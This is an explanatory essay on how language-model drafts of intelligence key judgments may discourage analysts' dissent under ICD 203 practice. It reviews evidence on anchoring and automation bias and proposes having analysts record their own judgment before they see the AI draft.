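# Protecting human analysts' dissent when AI writes the first draft

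## How intelligence judgments are written, and where AI drafts now enter

An intelligence assessment is a written answer to a question that a government cannot settle by direct observation, such as what another state intends or whether an armed group is about to strike. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pseudonym, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating both observation and interpretation to a service that can reach places they cannot. Analysts do the interpretation. Their information is incomplete and sometimes deceptive, so they often disagree, and US agencies have rules for recording a disagreement and its reasons where the reader will see them. A disagreement recorded this way is called a dissent.

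Those rules developed around text written by people. The CIA now plans to have language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, help write the main conclusions of its assessments. An AI draft is text containing analytic judgments that a language model wrote and that a human must then review, edit or approve. To see why an analyst who disagrees with an AI draft is in an unfamiliar position, it helps to know how an assessment is normally written.

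### From question to publication

Practice differs between agencies, and steps that take months for a major study may take only hours for an item in the next morning's briefing, but the order of the steps is roughly the same.

Suppose officials want to know whether an armed group will attack one of their embassies. Analysts first need to set a deadline so that the answer can be checked, and they settle on an attack within 60 days. An analyst can already object at this point, for instance by arguing that the group is more likely to attack a hotel than the embassy. Objecting is easy at this stage because nobody has written anything yet.

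Analysts then review the evidence, which includes reports from human sources, intercepted messages, satellite images and press coverage. They decide which reports matter, how far to trust each source and what is missing. Disagreement at this stage tends to be about particulars. For example, one analyst might think that a source who described an attack plan was repeating a rumor, while another points out that the same source has been right before.

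One analyst or a small team writes a draft, usually after reading the reports and rejecting some possible answers. Colleagues can ask the author why those answers were rejected. The draft opens with the key judgments, which state the main conclusions in a few sentences. Busy readers may stop there, so a dispute over one word in the key judgments can matter more than a dispute over several pages of the body.

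Senior analysts and managers in the author's agency review the draft for sourcing, logic and wording. The draft then goes into coordination, in which other analysts and agencies comment on it and agree to it, change it or register disagreement. A formal dissent normally enters the record at this stage. Raising an objection this late, when it would have changed a question at the start, means several offices must reopen a text they were ready to accept, often against a deadline.

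Intelligence assessments can be withdrawn or revised after publication. In February, CIA director John Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 products after a presidential advisory board reviewed hundreds from the past decade (CIA, 2026). A working analyst has less power, but can propose a new assessment or take a complaint about bias or poor method to an analytic ombuds, an official who hears such complaints in confidence. By the time an assessment is challenged in these ways, readers have seen the first version and may have acted on it.

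### What ICD 203 requires

The common rules for American assessments stand in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), or ICD 203 for short. ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, and ICD stands for Intelligence Community Directive. The directive sets five standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations and timely, and it must draw on all available sources. The fifth standard is that it must apply nine further standards of "tradecraft", the profession's word for its methods. Under those nine, an analytic product should:

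1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods;
2. express and explain the uncertainty of its major judgments;
3. keep the underlying information apart from the analysts' assumptions and judgments;
4. assess plausible alternative hypotheses, a step called analysis of alternatives;
5. be relevant to its readers and address the implications for them;
6. argue clearly and logically, with the main message up front;
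7. explain how its judgments have changed from earlier products, or that they have not;
8. make the most accurate judgments that the information allows, including difficult ones;
9. use visual material where it helps.

ODNI sets the vocabulary for expressing likelihood. Writers must choose from one of two sets of terms, and each term stands for a range of probability.

| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
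|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Likelihood describes how probable an event is, while confidence describes how well supported the judgment is, based on the amount and quality of the evidence and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Two analysts can agree that an attack is "unlikely" and still disagree about how much confidence that judgment deserves. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

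Under the standard of objectivity, ODNI tells analysts to be "alert to influence by existing analytic positions or judgments". This applies directly to AI drafts, although ODNI wrote it years before anyone had to review one. It most obviously covers an agency's own earlier assessments, which are awkward to contradict once the agency has endorsed them. But an AI draft is also an existing position as soon as it appears on the screen. It may influence analysts more than most existing positions do, because of anchoring (the pull of a first stated answer on later estimates) and automation bias (the tendency to follow automated output and discount information that contradicts it). ODNI also requires "practical mechanisms" against bias, but the passage doesn't specify which ones, or whether an analyst should see a draft before or after forming a view.

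A second directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or ICD 505, governs how the agencies acquire, use and oversee AI. It keeps intelligence personnel accountable for analysis that draws on AI. Agencies must also tell recipients of intelligence data when AI produced or substantially influenced what they receive, unless operational or security reasons prevent it.

### What the agencies have disclosed

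Most of the AI that agencies are known to use processes evidence. In a paper for the Aspen Institute, Ewbank (2024) described how the CIA used it to sort, translate and transcribe material so that analysts could get through more of it. The agency's OSIRIS platform goes somewhat further by summarizing large volumes of public information and letting analysts ask a chatbot questions, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. A summary can skew an analyst's view by what it omits, but the analyst still writes the conclusion.

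The clearest case of AI output going straight to readers is at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery. Its director, Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, said in June 2025 that the agency was labeling every AI-generated product "machine-generated GEOINT" (for geospatial intelligence) and that no humans were involved in sending those products out, Breaking Defense reported. Because these products derive from imagery, an analyst who doubts a count of aircraft on a runway can check it against the picture, which is not possible with a judgment about what a foreign leader intends.

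The evidence on written reports is less clear. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said on April 9, 2026, that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He was speaking at an event of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with technology and national security. Other outlets made stronger claims. A Politico story, reposted as Simple News Channel's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), called the report "autonomous", and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said that no human was involved in writing it. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), an admiring blog account by someone who was in the audience, adds that the report was a milestone for the Directorate of Operations,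 the branch that runs human sources. If that detail is right, and it rests on one witness, the document may have been raw reporting, a write-up of what a source had passed on, rather than finished analysis. None of these accounts gives the report's subject or explains what checks it went through, so they are poor evidence that AI has already drafted a published judgment.

On the public record, the agency still only plans to use AI to draft judgments. Ellis said that AI "coworkers" inside its analytic platforms would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. According to Government Executive, he said that "It won't do the thinking for our analysts" and that humans would stay involved. Politico quoted him as saying the coworkers would arrive "within the next couple of years" and that "human beings are the ones making key decisions". Within a decade,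 he expected officers to manage teams of AI agents and the agency to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner".

Drafting is harder to separate from deciding than that assurance implies. A key judgment is one or two sentences long, and most of its content is in the probability word. Whoever chooses "unlikely" for the draft has proposed the answer, and the human then decides only whether to overturn it. The planned comparison with tradecraft standards has a similar limit. Software can check whether a draft describes its sources or takes its probability words from a single set. But analysts disagree about whether the alternative hypothesis was the right one to consider and whether the judgment is correct, and a draft can pass every formal check and still be wrong on both.

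Later statements add little about drafting. In the CIA's text of his June 30 speech, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) promises "smart risks" and top tools for officers and says that "only people can decide which path to follow", but he does not mention AI drafts. According to MeriTalk, Ellis said on September 8 that the agency was already giving officers advanced AI models, but he did not specify whether analysts use them to write judgments. He also said that he wanted the CIA to have a "minimal workforce" in five years. He was speaking of the whole agency, but if the cuts include analysts, fewer colleagues will read each draft with a view of their own.

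There is no public count of how many intelligence products start from an AI draft, at the CIA or anywhere else. Ellis counted more than 300 AI projects for 2025, but that total includes translation and the processing of large datasets, so it can't be used to estimate the number of products that start from AI drafts. That number could be close to zero or already substantial.

The pressure to work faster is better documented. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst writing for the agency's Center for the Study of Intelligence, warns that intelligence agencies could become obsolete unless they change how they work. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief says an analyst may get machine-generated correlations in seconds and then wait hours or days for coordination, source checks and approval. It calls on leaders to redesign those steps without giving up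 rigor. Coordination is slow partly because people use it to disagree, so an agency that treats all the waiting as waste could easily cut dissent too.

### Disagreeing with a text that has no author

Rules on dissent assume that both sides of a disagreement are people, or agencies made up of people. Even the accuracy standard in ICD 203 refers to a person, since ODNI wants the message that reaches the customer to be the one "the analyst intended to send". An AI draft has no such analyst behind it. When a colleague writes "unlikely", others can ask which report persuaded her and what would change her mind. She may revise her judgment or defend it, and they learn something about the evidence either way.

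A language model will answer such questions too, but it generates a new answer each time, which may not reflect whatever led to "unlikely" in the draft. Its answers may also support one analyst's objection and then the next analyst's opposite view. The dissenter is really disagreeing with the colleague who approved the draft, who is accountable for the judgment under ICD 505 but may never have worked it out from the evidence.

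AI drafting also changes the order of the work. A human author reads the reports before reaching a conclusion, while a reviewer of an AI draft may read the conclusion first. Analysts then have to raise small disagreements about sources and interpretations as objections to finished prose, when they used to raise them before anything was written.

Suppose the agency gives the reporting on the embassy question to a language model, and the key judgment in the AI draft is that an attack within 60 days is "unlikely", which means 20–45%. One analyst, who has followed the group for some time, puts the probability at 60%, which is "likely" in ICD 203's vocabulary. A whole band, "roughly even chance", lies between her judgment and the draft's. Her estimate is 15 to 40 percentage points higher, depending on where in the 20–45% band the draft's estimate falls, which can't be determined from the word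 "unlikely" alone.

An ambassador may keep staff families at the post after reading "unlikely" but send them home after reading "likely". The analyst estimates a four in ten chance that no attack comes, so a quiet 60 days would not show that she was wrong, just as an attack would not show that the draft was wrong. Her colleagues have read the draft and found no fault with its sourcing or prose. If she lets it pass, the assessment will go out with "unlikely" at the top and no sign that anyone disagreed.

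## How an AI draft discourages disagreement

The analyst in the embassy case can still object to "unlikely", and the rules invite her to, but she now has to overturn an answer that she would once have helped to produce. Debora Pfaff, an associate professor of research at the National Intelligence University, argues in a June 2026 article in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, that this changes what an analyst does. Earlier technology, she writes, mostly changed the inputs to analysis by adding data and speeding up its processing, while people still did the reasoning and arguing. Generative AI also suggests hypotheses and builds a narrative, so Pfaff counts it as a co-author of the reasoning. The analyst, once the only one making sense of the evidence, becomes "an arbiter of synthetic cognition", someone who rules on reasoning that a machine has put together.

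Pfaff expects analysts to give too much weight to text that sounds authoritative, and to drift toward the most common interpretation because models tend to produce it. Junior analysts may lose some of the back-and-forth with mentors through which they learn judgment. Under a heavy workload, an analyst may simply accept what the model wrote. Her article is an argument without experiments or agency data, so it can't show how large these effects are. Psychologists and computer scientists have measured several of them separately, mostly in people who are not analysts.

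### Anchoring

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) recounts the best-known demonstration of anchoring, in which people saw a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of UN members that were African countries. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%, even though the number had nothing to do with the UN. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes anchoring as one of the most robust and widely replicated findings about human decisions.

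An AI draft is a better guide to the embassy than a wheel of fortune is to the UN, and that makes its influence harder to judge. If the model has read reports that the analyst hasn't, she should move some way toward its answer. Anchoring is whatever further movement the evidence does not justify. Suppose she reads "unlikely" and comes down from 60% to 50%. Her view is now "roughly even chance", the band next to the draft's, and a dissent over one band can look like a quibble. She may not know herself whether the evidence or the draft moved her, because she kept no record of her first estimate. (Recording a prior judgment, before the draft is visible, would supply one.)

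A manager might first notice that analysts' revisions almost never move a key judgment by more than one band, whatever the topic. This could simply mean the drafts are good, but it is a warning sign if analysts who have not read the draft give much more varied answers.

Having a second language model check the draft does not necessarily avoid the problem. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, which is mainly about models that grade text, concludes that seeing an earlier score compromises a model's independence as a judge. An agency that uses one model to check another's draft would be wise to hide the first model's probability from the second.

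### Automation bias

Researchers divide errors from automation bias, or over-reliance on automated output, into two types. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The AI draft might leave out a report that members of the group have rented a flat near the embassy, and the reviewer, seeing no gap in the text, never looks for it. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong output. The draft might dismiss a source as unreliable, and the reviewer might accept this even though the files show the source has been right before.

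The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research for policymakers, finds evidence of automation bias in several kinds of AI-assisted work, including medical diagnosis. In one experiment it describes, 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, and also when they had a more favorable attitude to AI. The review gives no effect size for either result. In another study it describes, people wrote with the help of a chatbot, and both the opinions in their texts and their own opinions shifted toward those the model suggested. Writing with a chatbot is closer to an analyst's work than annotation is, although these writers were not responsible for a judgment that officials would act on.

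The best evidence from a military setting comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether each pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The comparison group was 702 university-educated members of the public, aged 25 or under and from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

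Kahn and colleagues tested for automation bias in the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of those rounds (20 of 516), and the public did so in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). Both totals include rounds where the AI was right, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI, they estimated that cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

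The cadets' training may explain the gap, but the study can't establish that. Cadets volunteered for it, they knew more about AI, and they took part three years after the public did, when AI tools were far more familiar. They were also better at the task (77% correct in practice, against the public's 52%), so they needed advice less.

The result applies only partly to AI drafts. A viewer can check an answer by looking at an aircraft picture or a satellite image, but a reader cannot check a forecast that way. The study also could not test errors of omission, which may be the more serious type for a reviewer of finished text. Finally, every cadet gave an answer before seeing the advice. A reviewer who reads the AI draft first has no answer of her own to defend, so her error rate would probably be higher than the cadets'.

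The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an earlier experiment that used the aircraft task with 9,000 adults. According to Kahn and colleagues, over-reliance in that sample varied with people's AI background in a Dunning-Kruger pattern, named after the finding that people who know a little about a subject are often the most overconfident. An agency that gives analysts one short course on AI could in principle leave them with the level of knowledge at which over-reliance is greatest.

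More accurate models will not necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Someone who has approved 50 sound drafts has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one. Working with AI may also weaken people's skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which clinicians, after several months of working with AI, became about 6% worse at detecting tumors without it.

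In an office, errors of omission would show up as review comments that often correct the draft's sentences but rarely add a missing report or hypothesis. Reviewers who comment this way are probably not going back to the evidence. Errors of commission are easier to find afterwards, when a judgment fails and the contrary report turns out to have been in the file.

### The effort of a rebuttal

A model can produce a page of coherent argument in seconds. To rebut it, the analyst has to find the reports behind each claim, work out where the reasoning fails and write something that reads at least as well. If she has two hours before the deadline and the rebuttal needs four, she may let the draft through even though she is fairly sure it is wrong.

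The annotation experiment suggests that much smaller burdens are enough to discourage people from disagreeing. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution (2026)* summarizes older research showing that people are especially likely to skip their own checks of automated advice when their attention is stretched, as it is for most analysts on a deadline. It adds that language models, unlike older warning systems, supply a fluent explanation with their advice, and that this fluency makes the advice seem more credible. Analysts are therefore less inclined to check the draft, even though the explanation adds text that needs checking.

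An analyst could ask a language model to write her rebuttal, but the model may make it too neutral. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and allowed 55 of them to use a model. Extensive use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question. Participants chose how much to use the model, so some heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with. Analysts still have reason to be careful about using a model to write a dissent, since a dissent that ends up neutral doesn't serve its purpose.

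Abdulhai and colleagues also gave models 86 student essays from 2021 and found that the meaning shifted significantly even when they asked only for grammar corrections. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, and that "perhaps" America was not ready for them. The model reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and deleted "perhaps". Either change could alter the judgment in an intelligence assessment.

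When effort discourages analysts from disagreeing, they object less as deadlines approach. They raise doubts in conversation, but their written comments are only about wording. A manager can also ask how long it takes to trace one sentence of the draft to its sources. If it takes half an hour, few people will do it for a whole page.

### When colleagues have already accepted the draft

By the time the embassy draft reaches coordination, several people may have approved it. The analyst may then doubt herself because her colleagues may know something she doesn't, or keep quiet because objecting may annoy them, and either response looks like agreement to others.

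Wang and Kuang (2026), in *Beyond One User and One Model*, argue that teams tend to agree quickly when AI output is clean and well organized, and can therefore lose important distinctions in the data. They add that challenging a colleague's interpretation carries a high interpersonal risk in hierarchical teams. They are writing about academic teams that interpret research data, and the passage is a design proposal that draws on earlier work, but an intelligence agency is at least as hierarchical as a research group. *Design Guidance Towards Addressing Over-Reliance on AI in Sensemaking* (2026) also reports emerging evidence that groups passively follow AI systems that give them explicit instructions.

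An AI's answer seems to be much more persuasive when it comes with reasons. In the experiment reported in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), people made moral decisions and then saw answers that conflicted with their own. A bare answer from an AI had little influence, and some participants dismissed it as the work of a "soulless machine". When the AI also gave its reasoning, participants conformed about as often as they did to a human majority. The authors think that people who followed the human majority were mostly responding to social pressure, while those who read the AI's reasoning had changed their minds. Moral choices differ from forecasts, but an AI draft always comes with reasons. If the authors are right, some analysts who would have disagreed without the draft will have no private doubts for a manager to find.

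The main evidence on the other side is a small study of groups using AI to interpret a body of material together. Otsuka and Murata (2025), in *Reconfiguring Collaboration*, observed two groups of experienced facilitators and colleagues using a tool that sorts people's statements into clusters and proposes what each cluster means. Including the interviewer who operated the tool, one group had three members and worked for an hour and a half, and the other had four and worked for 11 hours. The researchers had expected that persuasive AI might lead the groups to agree too early, but the participants criticized its suggestions freely. One said the output was always "a bit off", which left room to join in, and nobody had to worry about hurting the author's feelings.

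The tool's design probably explains much of this. It offered tentative hypotheses about the group's own material, and it carried forward statements that fitted no cluster into the next round, so minority points kept coming back. A finished key judgment does neither. The study also had no comparison group, measured no effect size, and relied on what participants said in interviews. One of them admitted afterwards that he wasn't sure whether he had said some things because of the atmosphere in the room. So the study doesn't show that AI drafts are harmless to dissent, but it gives a reason to think a visibly provisional draft would attract more criticism than a polished one.

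Colleagues may also use AI to write their comments on the draft. A language model had written or heavily edited 21% of the peer reviews that Abdulhai and colleagues examined from a major 2026 machine learning conference. Scores in the AI-generated reviews were a full point higher on average. The papers and reviewers may have differed in other ways, but if the pattern holds in coordination, an office could receive several approving comments that nobody had thought much about.

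Timing is the best clue to conformity. If comments stop once a senior person or the lead agency has approved the text, later reviewers are probably responding to the approval. It is also a clue if someone says only after publication that they never really believed the judgment but everyone else seemed happy with it.

Researchers have also tried using AI to support the minority side, as in the 96-person experiment in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026). That work belongs with the methods for producing real alternatives.

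### Unequal blame

If the analyst lets "unlikely" stand and the group attacks, her share of the blame is small, because the model produced the judgment, a colleague approved it and several offices agreed. But if her dissent leads officials to evacuate the families and no attack comes, her name is on the dissent, and people may remember that she held up the product and caused an expensive false alarm.

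Kahn and colleagues cite several psychological studies in which people assigned less blame for harmful inaction than for harmful action, even when the outcomes were equivalent. Letting an AI draft pass feels like inaction, although the reader receives a judgment either way. The studies were not about intelligence agencies, and nobody seems to have measured how agencies divide blame between analysts who accepted an AI's judgment and analysts who opposed it.

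The asymmetry can also be reversed. People often react more strongly to an algorithm's mistake than to a human's, so after one notorious failure the analyst who trusted the machine might have to explain herself. The accountability rule in ICD 505 should discourage the excuse that the model was wrong. But a junior reviewer can know who is formally accountable for a judgment and still not know what will happen to her if she stays silent.

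An office's after-action reviews show whether it tends to blame dissenters or approvers. If reviewers ask the dissenter to justify her objection but never ask the approvers why they agreed, everyone who reads the review will learn that silence is safer. Reprisals in the agencies are more serious than an awkward review and need their own safeguards.

### An illustrative model of the decision to dissent

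A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how these pressures combine. It assumes that either the analyst or the draft is right, and that the analyst weighs only the consequences for herself.

Let *q* be her chance of being right. *G* is the credit she gets for a correct dissent, *L* is the penalty for a wrong one, *K* is the effort of dissenting, and *B* is the blame she bears for going along with an error. If she dissents, she gains *G* with probability *q*, loses *L* with probability 1 − *q*, and pays *K* either way:

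*qG* − (1 − *q*)*L* − *K*

If she stays silent and the draft is right, nothing happens to her. If she was right and the draft was wrong, she bears the blame *B*, so silence is worth −*qB*. She does better by dissenting when the first amount is larger than the second, which rearranges to:

*q* > (*L* + *K*) / (*G* + *L* + *B*)

The right-hand side is her dissent threshold, which is how sure she must be that she is right before speaking up is worthwhile for her. Suppose a colleague wrote the draft, and *G* = 2, *L* = 2, *K* = 0.5 and *B* = 2. The threshold is 2.5/6, or 0.42, so she will speak up even if she thinks she is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

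Now suppose a model wrote the draft. A wrong dissent looks worse because colleagues have already accepted the text (*L* = 3), the rebuttal takes longer (*K* = 1), and each person takes less of the blame for a shared error (*B* = 1). The threshold rises to 4/6, or 0.67. Any one of these changes alone would raise it only to 0.50.

In the embassy case, suppose that her superiors will judge her by whether the attack comes, which is a crude but common test of a probability. By her own estimate, *q* is then 0.6. With the same evidence and the same opinion, she would dissent from the colleague's draft but stay silent about the model's.

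Starting from the AI-draft case, each term offers a way to bring the threshold down again.

| Term | Change | New threshold | Safeguards that might achieve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L*, penalty for a wrong dissent | 3 to 2 | 0.60 | protection from reprisal; asking for disagreement as a routine step |
| *K*, effort | 1 to 0.5 | 0.58 | a short form for dissents; reserved time; links from each claim to its source |
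| *B*, blame for going along | 1 to 2 | 0.57 | a named person who answers for each approved judgment |
| *G*, credit for a correct dissent | 2 to 3 | 0.57 | a record of dissents that proved right, which counts in appraisals |

An agency should not make the threshold as low as possible. If wrong dissents carried no penalty and the other terms kept the values they had for the colleague's draft, the threshold would fall to 0.125. Analysts would then object with just over a one-in-eight chance of being right, and readers would soon learn to skip the objections. Raising *B* also has a drawback, because people may dissent only to protect themselves in case the draft is wrong.

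The formula also leaves out changes in *q*. Anchoring lowers *q* when it pulls the analyst's estimate toward the draft's. Automation bias can keep her from noticing the error at all, so she never considers whether to dissent. Reducing the personal penalty for dissent would not help in either case. Many analysts would also speak up from duty or stubbornness when the formula predicts silence.

Pfaff's five recommendations address several of these terms, although she does not put them that way:

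1. Mark which parts of a product AI contributed and describe the prompts, which should make the draft easier to check and so reduce *K*.
2. Enforce the existing requirements for dissent, devil's advocacy, alternative analysis and structured techniques. If everyone expects disagreement, *L* should fall.
3. Use several AI models together with human judgment, so that analysts don't all converge on one answer.
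4. Train analysts in the limits of AI, including invented facts, bias and overconfidence, which could give them a better sense of *q*.
5. Keep audit logs and hold after-action reviews of AI-derived judgments that led to mistakes. These could increase *B*, and *G* too if the reviews also credit whoever objected.

Pfaff's third recommendation could backfire, because the same answer from several models may look like strong evidence even if the models share a mistake. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which studied panels of AI advisers in an online experiment with 348 people, concludes that designers need to manage the pressure to conform. Pfaff's list also leaves out the order of work, so an agency could follow all five recommendations and still show every analyst the model's answer first.

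### Distrust of correct advice

An analyst can also be wrong to reject a draft. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer one's own judgment to automated advice, despite evidence that the advice is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

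Paul Meehl's 1954 book described a variety of settings where statistical predictions consistently beat the judgment of specialists, as Hood (2023) notes in *The Devil You Don't Know*, a monograph for the National Intelligence University. If an AI draft is right more often than the analyst who opposes it, a safeguard that encourages her to object could make the agency's assessments worse. In the model above, such an analyst overestimates *q*, and lowering her threshold only produces more bad dissents.

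In the West Point study, distrust looks far more common than over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the easier rounds and members of the public did so in 45.1%, a difference too small to be significant. If that is right, whatever made cadets better at resisting wrong advice did not also make them better at accepting correct advice.

Those percentages may be based partly on rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, though, and keeping an answer that the AI has just confirmed is not aversion. Kahn and colleagues describe selecting rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four out of nine conditions, would produce about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind, and the reported total is 516. The total for the public fits the same arithmetic. The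 researchers also say that they could not separate distrust of the system from ordinary confidence in a first answer. The study is therefore much better evidence about automation bias than about aversion.

It does contain a hint about how to avoid both errors. Cadets switched answers in 8.5% of cases when they were told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and in 4.6% when they were told it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made hardly any difference. An agency could similarly tell its reviewers how often the drafting system has been right on comparable questions, if it has kept records.

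It is not clear whether higher stakes make people more likely to rely on AI too much or too little. Horowitz and Kahn cite research on algorithm aversion in which people grew more cautious about algorithms as a decision became more important. *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026), a study of health professionals working on cardiac risk, reports the opposite concern, that over-reliance would increase under high stakes or pressure. These could both be true if people take more care over important decisions but less when they are rushed, and an embassy warning is both important and urgent.

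A manager can recognize aversion by what an analyst objects to. An averse analyst objects to the machine ("it doesn't understand this group") and can't point to a report the draft got wrong. She also rejects sound drafts about as often as poor ones, but someone has to compare her objections with what later happened to see this.

### Evidence from professionals

Professionals doing their own work seem less prone to automation bias than most of the experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed studies of people using AI advice and found nine with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine had recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or special knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when specialists did tasks that matched their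 real work, and all four studies that found no bias were of this type. The survey suggests that many earlier participants may have had no incentive to check the AI's recommendations.

That is reassuring about an analyst who has followed an armed group for years, but less so about a manager who approves 20 drafts a day on subjects she hardly knows, because her position is closer to the online workers'. Much intelligence analysis is also prediction, and according to the survey, most of the studies that found bias used prediction tasks, where the difficulty of predicting can make the bias worse.

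Of these studies, an experiment by Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, comes closest to testing analysts directly. The researchers recruited 70 US national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors, and 301 members of the public. Participants estimated a man's weight from a photograph and made three forecasts, including whether the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The researchers then gave them advice, attributing it to either an algorithm or other people, and let them revise their answers.

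Members of the public gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals heavily discounted advice from either source, and overall gave it about 0.6 standard deviations less weight than the public did. Logg and colleagues conclude that relying less on the algorithm hurt the professionals' accuracy. The advice was not always good. It gave a 12% chance that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack before the end of 2016, and one did so on December 29.

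The professionals in that experiment made their own estimates first, then received a number with no supporting argument. As with the cadets, this order is the reverse of reviewing an AI draft, where the argument comes first and may be the only one the reviewer reads. The professionals might be less stubborn if they read a draft before forming their own view.

Hood's experiments suggest a way to make specialists less stubborn without making them credulous. Experienced professionals were more accurate when the AI explained its recommendations in more detail, though self-rated experts engaged reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. When they could choose how much explanation to see, they were more accurate whichever level they chose, and they disliked the AI less. Self-described non-experts were more likely to accept recommendations when the presentation changed each time. An agency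 could easily apply both results by keeping the layout of its AI drafts constant and letting reviewers choose how much of the supporting argument to read.

None of these experiments gave working intelligence analysts an AI-written key judgment and counted how many objected. An agency could run that test with its own staff, using old questions whose answers it now knows. Half the analysts would read the AI draft first, and half would start from the evidence. The test would need both right and wrong drafts, because if every draft were wrong, a group that objected to everything would look better.

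## Keeping the analyst's judgment separate from the machine's

An agency can change the order of work without waiting for such a test. It can withhold the AI draft until the analyst has written down her own answer. If she later revises her answer to be closer to the draft, she and her managers can see how much she changed and why.

### Recording a judgment before opening the draft

The procedure has four steps:

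1. The analyst reads the evidence and records her answer, a probability and her two or three main reasons. The software stamps the entry with the time and locks it.
2. She opens the AI draft.
3. She lists the points on which the draft differs from her entry, including any report that appears in one and not the other.
4. For each difference she either keeps her view or changes it, and gives the reason in one line.

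In the embassy case, her entry would put an attack within 60 days at 60%, or "likely", mainly because members of the group have rented a flat nearby. The comparison might then look like this, with invented details:

| Point | Her prior judgment | AI draft | Outcome and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat near the embassy | Main reason for concern | Not mentioned | No change: the draft gives no reason for leaving the report out |
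| Source who described a plan | Credible | Unreliable | No change: two earlier reports from this source proved right |
| Arrest of two members last week | Had not seen the report | Main reason for doubt | Changed: expects a later attack, because the group must replace them |
| Probability within 60 days | 60%, "likely" | "Unlikely" | No change: the arrests cost the group about two weeks, not two months |

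An analyst can learn something from the AI's draft and still disagree with its main conclusion. If she does change her judgment, a useful reason includes a specific report or step in the argument. An analyst who can say only that "the draft makes a strong case" has probably been persuaded by the writing rather than the evidence.

The list is much easier to make if the draft separates facts from descriptions of them, because otherwise the analyst has to do this herself before she can say where she disagrees. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, gives the example of a surveillance team whose suspect drives through stop lights, goes the wrong way down a one-way street and pulls over. A model might summarize this as driving "evasively", which is a judgment about what he was doing. McMahon, a senior US government analyst who wrote the paper as a fellow at Harvard's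 Belfer Center, wants AI tools to give the team's observations and to cite a source for any such description.

The analyst needs to form her judgment from the reports themselves before she reads the draft. If she works from a summary by the model that wrote the draft, anything the model left out will be missing from both her judgment and the draft, and comparing the two won't reveal it.

Software could enforce the order by withholding the draft until the analyst files her entry. This would work on a platform that holds both the evidence and the draft, and the CIA's planned AI "coworkers" will run inside its analytic platforms, according to Defense One. Another opinion article in The Cipher Brief recommends building tradecraft standards into AI tools, and this one would be simple to add.

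### When the step is worth the time

An analyst who already knows the reporting might need ten minutes to record a prior judgment. One who doesn't might need several hours, and an office may feel that it bought the AI to save those hours. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that these pressures rarely show up as immediate errors. An office that skipped recording prior judgments would therefore probably produce reports faster right away and see no obvious harm for a long time.

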